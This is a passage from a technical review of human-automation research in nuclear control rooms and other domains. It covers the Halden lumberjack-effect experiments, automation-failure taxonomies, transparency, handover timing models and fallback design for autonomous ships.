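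Crews can reach a good result in several ways, so response times alone are a poor measure of how well they did. Halden's researchers also use the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Before the sessions, experts in running the plant work out the best response to each scenario and break it into items worth up to three points each. For a stuck valve, a crew might earn three points for closing the backup valve at once, one for closing it late and none for leaving it open. An expert scores each item while watching the crew, and the crew's overall score is the average of its item scores.

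Researchers can use OPAS to compare displays, but Lau and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether a crew did well enough in absolute terms, so it would not settle a validation trial for a licence. The expert rating the crew can also see which display they are using, and might mark a favoured design generously. Earlier studies make this possible bias less of a worry, because they found that live ratings agreed well with simulator logs and video.

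Researchers make the best use of such small samples by testing every crew under every condition and comparing each crew with itself, which keeps differences in skill between crews out of the comparison. These experiments can still miss real effects. If automation slowed crews by 30 seconds on average, and the slowdown had a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, an experiment with eight crews would miss the effect about three times out of four.

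### The lumberjack effect with licensed crews

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested it with licensed crews, using data from a 2002 Halden experiment that was not designed to test the effect.

Eight crews of three used an on-screen procedure system that could take over some of the work. Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three increasing levels of automation.

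The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, the same kind of fault as at Three Mile Island and Beznau. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for its next step. The crew's best response was to close a block valve in the same line. The experimenters then added a disturbance, such as a steam leak or a failed cooling pump. Later, the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system back into use, which made the stuck valve a concern again.

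To measure awareness, the researchers asked the operators after each scenario to rate how important each of eight plant readings had been. They then counted how often the operators agreed with experts.

| Measure | Effect of more automation | Direction the lumberjack effect predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect | Slower after a failure |
| Task performance (OPAS) | No significant effect | Worse after a failure |
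| Workload | No significant effect | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Operators' rating of their cooperation with the automation | Worse | None stated |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | Worse, by implication |

The awareness result contradicts the prediction, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give an effect size of 0.30, meaning that automation accounted for 30% of the relevant variation. That figure is for a straight-line trend across the four conditions. The overall test in the same slides (F = 2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom) has a p-value of 0.05 and corresponds to about 11% of the variation.

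The analysis also appears to have treated the 22 operators as independent, since it has 63 degrees of freedom, although they worked in eight crews and members of a crew saw the same events. If so, the p-value is probably too small. The same caution applies to the operators' ratings of cooperation and out-of-the-loop problems, but those effects were stronger, accounting for 41% and 20% of the variation.

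### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning were challenging.

In the experiment, a valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid that helps with faults could easily make crews better at handling one. Wickens and colleagues wanted a test in which the procedure system itself suddenly disappears, suggests a wrong step or fails to report something critical.

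This is the most serious objection. The procedure system did get stuck, and the crews had to work out for themselves what to do next, as can happen when automation fails. But the system never gave them false advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught false advice more often than the Berlin students did.

The awareness questions were about importance, and an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. SAGAT would test whether the operator knows the valve's position, because its questions are about current values. Wickens and colleagues also thought the Halden measure depended partly on general knowledge of the plant.

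General knowledge cannot easily explain the improvement, though, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation and presumably knew the plant equally well each time. Something about the automated conditions seems to have helped them pick out what mattered. The timing is a bigger problem, because operators answered at the end, when they might have understood a fault that had baffled them half an hour earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the choice partly by arguing that nobody has a fully validated awareness measure for process control and that freezing the simulator interrupts the work. Both points are reasonable, but a rating of importance given at the end still doesn't show what the crew knew when the valve stuck.

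**Nobody measured routine performance.** Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that they had no such measure, and without one an experiment can test only half of the trade-off. If the procedure system gave the crews little help while it was running, they would have had little to lose when it stopped.

Another experiment from 2002, on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, partly fills this gap. Jamieson and Skraaning report that more highly automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not change failure performance, awareness or workload. The experiment therefore found the routine benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts, but not the decline in failure performance and awareness. However, the participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. The published statistics also imply that there were only about six of them.

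With only eight crews, the experiment may have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, calculated a power of 94%, and again found no significant effect (p = 0.78 and 0.70).

This answers much of the objection. But any calculation of statistical power assumes a particular effect size, and a smaller effect could still have gone undetected. An estimate of the largest slowdown compatible with the data would be more useful to a designer than another p-value, because the designer could then decide whether a slowdown of that size mattered.

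The crews reported more difficulty as automation increased, which is consistent with the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not declined and operators may dislike unfamiliar automation. Wickens and colleagues asked why the ratings had been collected if they deserved so little weight.

The operators' ratings of the automation deserve more attention than they got. Skilled crews can compensate for a poor design for some time before their performance scores drop, so complaints from professional operators are an early warning that is easy to collect. But if the crews were compensating by working harder, their workload ratings should have risen, and they did not rise significantly. The operators' ratings are therefore evidence that they found the automation awkward, but only weak evidence that it made them less safe.

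### What is left of the dispute

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning conceded little to the five objections and continued to warn designers that the lumberjack effect lacks support in complex work. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open.

Each side is right about a narrower claim than the one it defended. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that a prediction drawn mainly from student experiments does not necessarily hold for crews using a computerised procedure. They have not shown that the prediction is useless, since designers still have to worry about an aid that gives the wrong instruction. Their result offers some reassurance about automating procedure steps when a valve might fail, but hardly any when the procedure system itself might be wrong.

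Other experiments are inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students and added one of their own. Most of the entries in their table are zeros, which mean only that no difference reached statistical significance. Two of the four experiments were also small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other. Critics have since pointed out that three of the four trended towards worse performance with more automation, or with an unreliable aid, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.16. These trends are weak evidence, but it would be odd to count them as evidence against the effect.

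### Looking for operators out of the loop

Halden's researchers had also tested directly for the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, and the researchers expected at least some of them to lose track of it.

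Jamieson and Skraaning describe how the team searched the results in stages:

1. They looked for outliers in the performance data, where awareness or task scores were unusually poor. These were *possible* out-of-the-loop events.
2. Experts on the plant reviewed them and kept the *probable* ones.
3. Experts then examined each probable event closely to find the *true* ones.

The team had simulator logs, video and debriefing interviews. During the session, an expert also pressed one button when the crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it came back in. The team identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, compared with 127 cases in which the crew was in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

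The method has an advantage over most laboratory studies because the Halden team did not assume that automation was to blame for a low score, which can also come from a confusing scenario, a weak crew or a bad guess. But each stage could only discard events, so the search would have missed operators who had lost track of the plant without making a visible mistake. A strict enough definition of a true event will also leave very few, so the result depends heavily on the experts' judgement.

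The experiment also had no manual condition for comparison. It varied the transparency of the automation, the number of units the crew watched, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, but not how much the automation did. Operators who see a plant start itself up for the first time are likely to watch it closely, but their successors may not once such start-ups are routine.

In a 1998 Halden study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to verify those classifications from the simulator's records. They counted how many automatic devices had acted and for how long, then subtracted the work that operators had done by hand. Different formulas gave different results, and almost any scenario could count as highly automated if the formula was chosen to suit it.

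In a microworld, the experimenter sets the degree of automation, for example by having one aid only diagnose and another also act. A real plant has hundreds of automatic devices that start and stop as conditions change, so its overall degree of automation may have no single value. This makes it hard to say that one plant is more automated than another, or to apply a general rule about the effects of more automation. A designer can still compare two versions of one procedure system, because they differ in known ways.

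### What counts as an automation failure

The objection about the valve led to a broader debate about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined "automation failure" either so narrowly or so broadly that the term explained little. They reviewed three aviation events that the narrow definition would exclude, and proposed several groups of failures. The examples in this table are accidents described earlier, and their grouping is debatable.

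| Kind of failure | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses a function, for example through a software fault or a loss of power | The stalled alarm program in Ohio |
| Systemic | The automation acts on a bad reading, or follows its logic in conditions that the logic does not suit | The condenser valves at Fukushima, which closed when their control circuits lost power |
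| Interaction breakdown | The operator cannot see or follow what the automation is doing | The green light for manual pressure control on the Helios flight |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up or use the automation wrongly, often because of poor training, design or policy | The pressure selector left in manual on the same flight |

The Helios accident appears twice because the categories overlap, as several commentators complained. Someone left a switch in the wrong position, and the panel made the mistake easy to miss. An investigator who had to choose one category would leave out either the mistake or the panel's role.

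Fifteen commentaries followed. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification based on the division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a system of many people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, saw limits to the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand, and recommended keeping several definitions.

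Mumaw's view appeals to display designers because a pilot or reactor operator who sees a wrong reading does not care which component the engineers hold responsible. It is less helpful for planning an experiment, because operators need different things when an aid stops working, when it gives false advice and when a sensor gives it wrong data. A crew whose aid has stopped must be able to do the job by hand. A crew given false advice needs an independent way to check it, and a second sensor does not help if the fault lies in the aid's reasoning.

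A researcher who stages only sudden stoppages will therefore learn about manual skill but very little about checking. Experimenters seem to have favoured a few kinds of failure. Reviewers who sorted 93 failures from driving research into Skraaning and Jamieson's groups found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

One critic of the classification objected that nobody had shown that operators respond differently to each group in it, and nobody has yet. Halden's successor programme has begun experiments on systemic failures with reactor crews, which should help. For the stuck relief valve, it is practical to describe what happened: a component broke, the procedure system halted, and the crew had to find the block valve. A designer can use that result without deciding whether to call it an automation failure.

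### Showing what the automation is doing

Skraaning and Jamieson report more encouraging results on transparency. Reactors contain many small automatic devices that act without notifying the operator, who may see a valve fail to open without knowing why. Halden's researchers distinguish five types of these devices. The last column gives examples of what a transparent display might add.

| Device | What it does | What a display might show |
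|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action that would be unsafe at that moment | Which condition is keeping the valve shut |
| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as level or pressure | The target, and which way the controller is moving the valve |
| Limitation | Keeps operating values within set limits | That it is holding power down, and because of which reading |
| Protection | Keeps safety-critical values within limits | Which signal shut the reactor down |
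| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in sequence | The current step and the next one |

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three full-scope experiments with licensed crews. Two made component-level devices visible, which improved the crews' performance. In the third, automation took over executing procedures and separate displays presented it as an agent with its own activities, but this did not produce the same benefits.

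The experiments differed in both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so either could explain why their results differed. Transparency may help with small devices but not with an agent that runs a procedure. Or operators may have gained from seeing an interlock's status next to the valve it blocks, and gained nothing from a separate window that they had to remember to look at. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with the procedure agent's activity shown on the ordinary plant displays.

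An agent may also be harder to make transparent than an interlock. A display can give the whole reason for an interlock in one line, whereas software working through a long procedure has a goal, a current step, assumptions and a plan. Showing all of these gives the operator more to read, while showing only some requires the designer to guess which will matter. Controllers that diagnose faults and make plans are more like the procedure agent than an interlock, so their designers should not count on the first two results.

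### Displays for faults that nobody foresaw

Designers normally decide what to display by listing the tasks operators will perform and the faults they may meet. This method leaves out faults that nobody anticipated. Ecological interface design instead starts from the physical relationships that must hold in the plant whatever happens, and shows them graphically.

An ecological display for the steam generator, for example, might show the water entering and the steam leaving as two bars that should match. If they differ and no known process explains the difference, water is going somewhere it shouldn't. The operator can see this even if the designer didn't predict which pipe would leak.

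Lau and colleagues compared three displays for the turbine side of the plant. The traditional display was a computer version of the plant's old wall panels, with diagrams of pipes and valves. The advanced display kept the diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics chosen by process experts. The ecological display showed quantities such as the flow of mass and energy. Each crew used each display in two scenarios, one that plant procedures covered and one that they did not.

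The ecological display gave a clear advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered, which is when it should matter most to someone watching an automated plant. Otherwise the three displays performed about equally, even after the alarm in the same scenarios, where the theory also predicted a benefit. So the display seems to have helped operators notice an unfamiliar problem but not solve it.

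The statistical evidence is weaker than the use of a full-scope simulator and licensed operators might suggest. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation, but the display had no significant effect overall (p = 0.41). With six crews, the best-performing combination has only six observations, each five to ten minutes long.

Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, to isolate how well each display supported problem solving. But the newer displays seem to have reduced workload, and adjusting for something a display changes can understate or exaggerate the display's effect. Comparing the unadjusted scores would have been a useful check. The result agrees with earlier laboratory studies of ecological displays, which makes it more believable. Repeating the experiment with other crews, scored by experts who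 could not see the screens, would be more useful than further analysis of these six crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning worked on this study, the transparency experiments and the lumberjack test. Their experience with real crews is hard to match, but a field that relies so much on one laboratory and a few researchers has few independent checks on the habits they share.

### The regulator's test facility

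The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to get more data by making the experiments cheaper. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1* that much of the agency's guidance on control rooms comes from aviation and the military and may not carry over to reactors. The agency already had Halden's experiments, a database of training sessions with licensed operators, and published research on novices outside the nuclear industry. In 2012 it began a project to buy a low-cost simulator. The test facility now has sites at the agency's headquarters and the University of Central Florida.

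Many of the participants are students who play reactor operators. The researchers removed many controls from the simulated panels so that newcomers would find the panels about as complex as operators find the full versions. A member of the research team plays the senior operator and gives the instructions, which keeps the sessions similar. The students do three kinds of task: checking a reading or setting, watching for a change, and operating a control. In the first experiments, watching for a change always produced the highest workload. Former operators later showed similar workload patterns, with some differences in detail.

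This design falls between a microworld and Halden. It uses a realistic reactor simulation and allows larger samples, but students can only follow rules and carry out practised actions. They cannot diagnose an unfamiliar fault because they don't know the plant. The design is therefore suited to studying screens, procedures and workload, but it is of little use for studying unfamiliar faults, when an autonomous controller is most likely to need a person.

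*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, compares two ways of automating emergency procedures. In one, the automation waits for the operator's consent, and in the other it goes ahead unless the operator objects. The second, more automated version produced faster responses in some tasks but did not consistently reduce workload. It sometimes increased workload, especially the feeling of time pressure, mostly in the simpler tasks. A plausible reason is that operators can set the pace when the system waits for consent but face a deadline when it acts by default.

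Watkins and colleagues measured workload with several questionnaires and by recording brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and heart rhythm. The physical measures showed differences that the questionnaires did not. With that many measures and three kinds of task, some differences will reach significance by chance, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result. Both this pattern and the Halden result conflict with the lumberjack effect's prediction of lower workload, although the 2014 meta-analysis had found only weak evidence on workload.

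Trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two versions. It depended more on participants' prior attitudes. Those who expected automation to be perfect reported higher workload and performed less consistently. Watkins and colleagues suggest training to address such expectations, which fits the Berlin finding that people checked an aid more carefully after seeing it make a mistake. Neither result comes from licensed crews. A Halden-style experiment in which the procedure system proposes a wrong step with no sign of uncertainty would test both the training and the lumberjack effect.

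## Handing control from the machine to the operator

When the procedure system at Halden could not continue past a stuck relief valve, the crew had to work out what to do next themselves. Designers can analyse a handover like that on paper before a crew faces it. They list what the machine and the operator each have to do, estimate how long those tasks take, and compare the total with how long the plant can go without intervention.

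### The sequence

Suppose a partly closed valve upstream restricts the flow of feedwater to a steam generator. The level controller keeps opening its own valve to compensate. Once that valve is fully open, the water level falls from 44% by 1.3 percentage points a minute, and it will reach the 11.5% shutdown limit in 25 minutes. The figures are invented.

| Step | On the steam generator | Time |
|---|---|---|
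| Detect the limit | The controller finds its valve fully open and the level still falling, and rules out shrink | 5 min |
| Alert | An alarm with only this meaning sounds | At once |
| Summarise | The display shows the level, its rate of fall, the valve position and the time left | 2 min to read |
| Offer options | Reduce power, start another pump, or send someone to find the blockage | 1 min to choose |
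| Orient | The operator checks level and flow on other instruments | 3 min |
| Accept and act | The operator takes control, the display confirms it, and the operator reduces power | 2 min |
| Fall back | If nobody accepts, the controller reduces power itself, and the protection system shuts the reactor down at 11.5% | Until the limit |

A controller that compensates well for a fault hides it until the controller reaches its limit. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) describes such "brittle failures", in which performance collapses suddenly, whereas manual control usually gets worse slowly enough for someone to notice. The alert should therefore depend on how much the controller is compensating as well as on the result. In this event, an alarm set to sound when the level reaches 31% would go off after ten minutes, five minutes later than the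 check on the valve.

The controller should keep doing what it can until the operator accepts control. Otherwise nobody will be in control for a few minutes, and the operator may think the controller is still running the system while the controller may operate as if the operator has taken over.

### Bumpless transfer

Engineers have largely solved one part of the problem, which is to keep the valve still while control changes hands. They call this bumpless transfer. A simple proportional-integral controller, less elaborate than the one on the steam generator, calculates its output as

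u = K × e + I

As before, e is the error and K is the gain, and I is the integral term. Suppose an operator has been holding a valve 40% open by hand and switches it back to automatic when K = 2 and e = 3. The proportional term, Ke, is 6, so the output will start at 40% only if I is 34.

If the controller keeps integrating while it is disconnected, its integral term I drifts. With an integral time of two minutes, a steady error of 3 adds 3 points a minute, which takes I from 34 to 50 in a little over five minutes. The output then jumps to 56% when automatic control resumes. Engineers call this drift windup, and they prevent it by continually resetting I to the operator's output minus K × e during manual control. When the operator takes over from the controller, manual control starts from the controller's last output.

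Control can pass smoothly to an operator who does not know the state of the plant. In the feedwater example, a bumpless transfer to manual leaves the valve fully open and causes no disturbance on the screen. The operator still has to find out that the valve cannot open any further and that the level is moving toward the point that triggers a shutdown.

Returning to automatic control can also mislead people. The output starts at 40%, as intended, then climbs by 3 points a minute because the error is still there. If the operator had held the valve at 40% for a reason the controller has no data on, such as maintenance work downstream, the smooth start only makes the conflict take longer to notice.

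### Time available and time required

Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often people fail at tasks in a plant, compare the time available for a response with the time it requires. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* defines these times for a reactor accident. The system time window runs from the reactor's shutdown to an undesired end state. Operators have to work out a response and carry it out in the part of the window that remains after they get a cue. In the feedwater example, the window starts when the level begins to fall and lasts 25 minutes. The cue comes after 5 minutes, which leaves the operator 20.

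Some crews are much slower than others, so analysts describe the time required with a distribution. They often choose a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The chance that a crew is too slow is then

P(too slow) = 1 − Φ( ln(T / m) / σ )

The share of crews that fail to act in time is 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ), where T is the time available, m is the median time crews need, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their times, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a median of 8 minutes and σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of crews would take between 4.4 and 14.6 minutes. If 20 minutes are available, ln(20/8)/0.6 is 1.53, so about 6% of crews would fail to act in time.

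| Case | Time available | Median | σ | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after 5 minutes | 20 min | 8 min | 0.6 | 6% |
| Alert after 10 minutes | 15 min | 8 min | 0.6 | 15% |
| Late alert, better summary | 15 min | 6 min | 0.6 | 6% |
| Crews more alike | 20 min | 8 min | 0.4 | 1% |
| Crews less alike | 20 min | 8 min | 0.8 | 13% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so a summary that saves the operator two minutes makes up for an alert that comes five minutes late. The spread between crews matters just as much, but a designer who asks only how long the task takes will miss it. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk from this spread. In the example, the median time passes the test with 12 minutes to spare, but the 95th percentile, 21.5 minutes, fails.

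The calculation assumes that the time available is known exactly, that the clock starts when the crew notices the alert, that the median comes from the same task with the same displays, and that everyone who acts in time does the right thing.

A method from the NRC, called IDHEAS-ECA, relaxes two of these assumptions. It gives the time available a distribution of its own. If that distribution were lognormal too, with a median of 20 minutes and σ = 0.3, the combined spread would be √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67 and the failure rate would rise to about 9%. It also counts mistakes separately from slowness:

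P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt is the chance of running out of time, and Pc is the chance of a mistake by a crew with enough time. If 2% of crews chose the wrong action, the original 6% would become 8%. Mistakes caused by feeling rushed belong in Pc, so the 6% covers only crews that work at a normal pace and run out of time.

### How well data support the curve

NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required. They rely on a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory analysis that compared four kinds of curve with completion times from older simulator experiments and found that the lognormal fitted best. Its general shape is also right, since most crews finish near the median and a few take far longer. But the estimated chance of running out of time depends on those few slow crews, and a study of 20 crews would include only one or two from the slowest 6%, which is hardly enough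 to estimate the curve's upper tail. The staff found too little information to recommend any distribution for the time available, and they suggest trying several.

Standard distributions fit the times for individual steps less well. In *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park (2025) tested 13 distributions against the times 20 students and 20 professionals took for each type of step in a simulated tube rupture on Rancor. The lognormal was an acceptable fit for the time both groups took to operate a control. None of the 13 fitted the times for looking for information or obtaining it, in either group. This is a problem for modelling handovers, where finding out what is going on may be most of the work. The total time for a response could still be roughly lognormal even if the times for its steps are not.

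In *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives*, an earlier paper on the Rancor data, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) suggest that participants may have been learning the interface as they went, since each ran six scenarios in one sitting. They also report that students took 11.9 seconds on average to operate a control and professionals took 7.2, so a median measured on students would overstate how long a handover takes.

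Estimates of the median response time are weak even for professional operators. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared response times from a full-scale simulator with an older model that has separate curves for skilled, rule-following and problem-solving behaviour. The times agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to which kind of behaviour the analyst had chosen, and the comparison cast doubt on the proposed ways of estimating the median. When nobody has measured the median, analysts ask operators to estimate it. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), written by the US power industry's research institute and the regulator, lists among the sources of uncertainty the accuracy of those estimates and what to do when operators disagree.

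These curves are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting a failure rate. A moderate error in the median would change the 6% figure, but a late alert would still more than double the failures.

### What turbine operators do

*Automation Inflicted Differences on Operator Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Andersson and Osvalder, 2007) examines handovers at Sweden's Ringhals nuclear plant by comparing manual and automatic work when starting and stopping turbines. Time pressure and the criticality of the situation affected performance and mental workload more than the level of automation did. Andersson and Osvalder did not propose general guidelines on automation because the situations differed too much, and a hard task at one level of automation is difficult to compare with an easy task at another. They did suggest "control gates", points at which the operator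 must confirm that the automatic procedure is going as expected before it continues.

For *Levels of Automation and User Control*, Andersson (2008) interviewed seven turbine operators from Oskarshamn 3 during their annual simulator training. Their system has a manual mode, an automatic mode that runs through its sequences unaided, and a step mode that carries out one sequence and then waits. The operators often preferred step mode because it kept the machine's speed and accuracy while leaving them in control. In automatic mode, they could fall behind the sequences.

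Andersson's later thesis, which draws on the same interviews, describes what happens when the automation fails during a start-up. The operator drops at once from step mode to manual and has to stay there until someone finds the fault. The automation's panel lists program steps in text but does not show the process itself, so the operator gathers that information from wall panels, computers, paper tables and logic diagrams. A condition that lapses for a moment makes a light blink, but the control room's event list does not record it, so an operator who saw the blink cannot look up its cause. Troubleshooting is easier from step mode, because the operators know which step the automation has reached.

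The interviews show that the slow part of a handover is rebuilding an understanding of the plant from four kinds of source. The mode changes instantly, but this could take much longer than the three minutes in the invented example. Nobody timed a handover, and seven interviews at one plant cannot show how often handovers go wrong.

### When nobody accepts

The Oskarshamn system has eight "stable states", from a turbine at standstill to one supplying the grid. If something goes wrong, the turbine falls back to the highest state it can hold. This gives operators time to think, but they dislike unnecessary fallbacks because reconnecting the plant to the grid takes time and costs money. They also had trouble seeing how long a condition had been met, and starting a sequence with a condition unmet could trigger a fallback.

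Ship designers face the same problem with remote operators. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) works from a draft international code for autonomous ships. Under the draft, a ship outside its operating limits must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The navigation system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

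One system uses a model that interprets camera images to choose a cautious manoeuvre from a short list of paths already checked for open water, or to hold position. In 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the slower models' scene understanding. One run on the water tested the whole sequence from alert to human control. Restricting the model to a short list is sensible because a fallback that could make new plans would be another autonomous controller and would need its own fallback.

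Christensen and colleagues also collect evidence on how long the fallback has to last. In initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels, takeovers could take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Survey results for merchant ships suggest that takeovers take minutes, including the walk to the controls. Another study found that performance was worse when one operator supervised three vessels instead of one.

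A boat can often hold its position while it waits for the operator, but reactors and cabins need more demanding fallbacks. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, so its fallback has to include cooling. A cabin needs a separate air supply, and the crew has until that supply runs out to respond. The Helios autopilot kept the aircraft flying for as long as it could, but this did not help anyone on board. A specification therefore has to state how long the fallback can last and confirm that it does not depend on whatever has just failed.

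### Calculating when to switch

Some control theorists want to calculate the best moment for a handover. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats the human and the machine as a team that minimises one shared cost. Let D be the expected future cost if the machine keeps control minus the cost if the human has it. Let h be the cost of the human taking over, in attention and risk, and let a be the cost of the machine's part in an agreed handover. If the machine has not agreed, the human's attempt to take over succeeds only with probability p.

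Comparing the losses shows that an agreed handover is better than leaving the machine in control when D is greater than h + a, and a one-sided takeover is better than leaving it in control when D is greater than h/p. In one of their examples, h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, so an agreed handover is better when D is above 0.55. With the same h, a one-sided takeover that works 70% of the time (p = 0.7) is better when D is above 0.5, but if it works only 40% of the time, D must be above 0.875. An unreliable takeover button is therefore a reason to make the machine request help sooner.

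The published rule for agreed handovers is different, and it appears to be wrong when p is low. It sets the threshold at a/(1 − p), which is 0.33 for p = 0.4. A team following it at D = 0.4 would lose 0.55 to save 0.4. The proof compares an agreed handover only with a one-sided takeover, not with leaving the machine in control.

In a lane-keeping example, nearly all of the switching policy's gain came from assuming that the human steers better than the machine. The policy's worst-case cost was 18.65% lower than that of a machine that always drove, but a human who always drove achieved a 17.64% reduction. No people took part in the example, which lasts three seconds and assumes that the human takes over fully within a tenth of a second. To be useful in a control room, the model would need to represent an operator who performs badly for the first several minutes and then improves, with the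 delay and the costs measured on real crews.

### Design choices and their costs

An earlier alert gives the operator more time but is more often unnecessary. In the feedwater example, alerting five minutes sooner prevents about 8 failures in every 100 real handovers. If it also caused ten needless alerts for each real one, it would be worthwhile only if a needless alert did less than about 0.8% as much harm as a failed handover. Needless alerts could also lead the crew to respond more slowly. If the median response time rose from 8 minutes to 10.7, the benefit of alerting sooner would be gone.

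A gradual transfer lets the operator take over one function at a time, or approve single steps while the machine still does the work. It suits slow processes and gives the operator time to catch up. But control is divided during the transfer, and two people may disagree about who controls a valve. An abrupt transfer avoids this confusion, but everything the operator doesn't yet know becomes a problem at once.

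Regular manual practice counters the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, though it takes time from other work. On the turbines Andersson studied, a full start-up or shutdown normally takes two shifts and ideally happens once a year, and the plant has seven shift teams. If duty were assigned at random, a given team would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the start-up three years in a row. Simulator training is annual and prioritises emergencies. Practice on the live plant also carries risk. One operator told Andersson about accidentally shutting down the turbine during a test programme, after starting a sequence without noticing that a condition had not been met.

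Designers also have to decide who confirms the handover. If the machine waits for an operator to accept control, it may wait too long, but if it hands over after a countdown, nobody may be there to take control. A button press is weak evidence of understanding, as shown by the Berlin students who opened the right readings but misremembered them. Asking the operator to choose between options that suit different plant states would be a better test, though it would take some seconds.

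A second person adds less protection if both people rely on the same alert. The fire guidelines from EPRI and NRC initially treat two actions by one crew on the same cue as completely dependent, so a crew that fails at one is assumed to fail at the other. A repeated alarm has similar limits. NRC analysts may count on a crew to recover from a missed step only if a cue reveals the failure, someone has the job of watching for that cue, and enough time remains to correct it.

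### Should short-notice handovers exist?

One objection is that a machine should never hand over control at short notice, because the operator is least prepared when the machine has failed. On this view, designers should make the controller able to cope or make the plant safe without human action, and treat any remaining need for a quick human response as a design fault.

The time test mostly supports the objection. In the example, 78% of crews would be too slow if they had 5 minutes' notice. Reducing that share to below 1% takes about four times the median, or 32 minutes, and reducing it to below 0.1% takes 51 minutes. Better displays can shorten the median, but they will not cut an eight-minute task to one minute. Faults that allow only a minute need the reliable automatic response that Bainbridge called for.

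Having an automatic fallback does not mean designers can remove the operator's role. A controller copes with faults that someone anticipated or that its training covered, and the fallback can fail too. A turbine operator also loses hours of production each time the fallback takes over, and a grid would be less safe if every generator disconnected itself whenever its controller was unsure, as the Iberian cascade suggests.

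A more practical version of the objection is that safety should never depend on *prompt* acceptance. In the feedwater example, a fallback that safely held the plant for another hour would raise the time available from 20 minutes to 80. The formula then gives about 6 failures in 100,000, which is too low to be credible, because wrong diagnoses and faults in the fallback would be far more common than crews taking over 80 minutes. The crew's main difficulty would then be understanding the problem rather than responding in time, and displays and training can do more to help with that. The operator would still need a way to take control early, since the controller may fail to detect that it is outside its limits and never raise the alert.

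## Overriding the machine: standards and their reasons

Operators sometimes take control before the controller signals that it needs help. Such an override can save a plant from a faulty controller, but it can also interrupt the automatic actions that were protecting the plant. Nuclear, space, medical and European rule-makers have each had to decide when to allow overrides.

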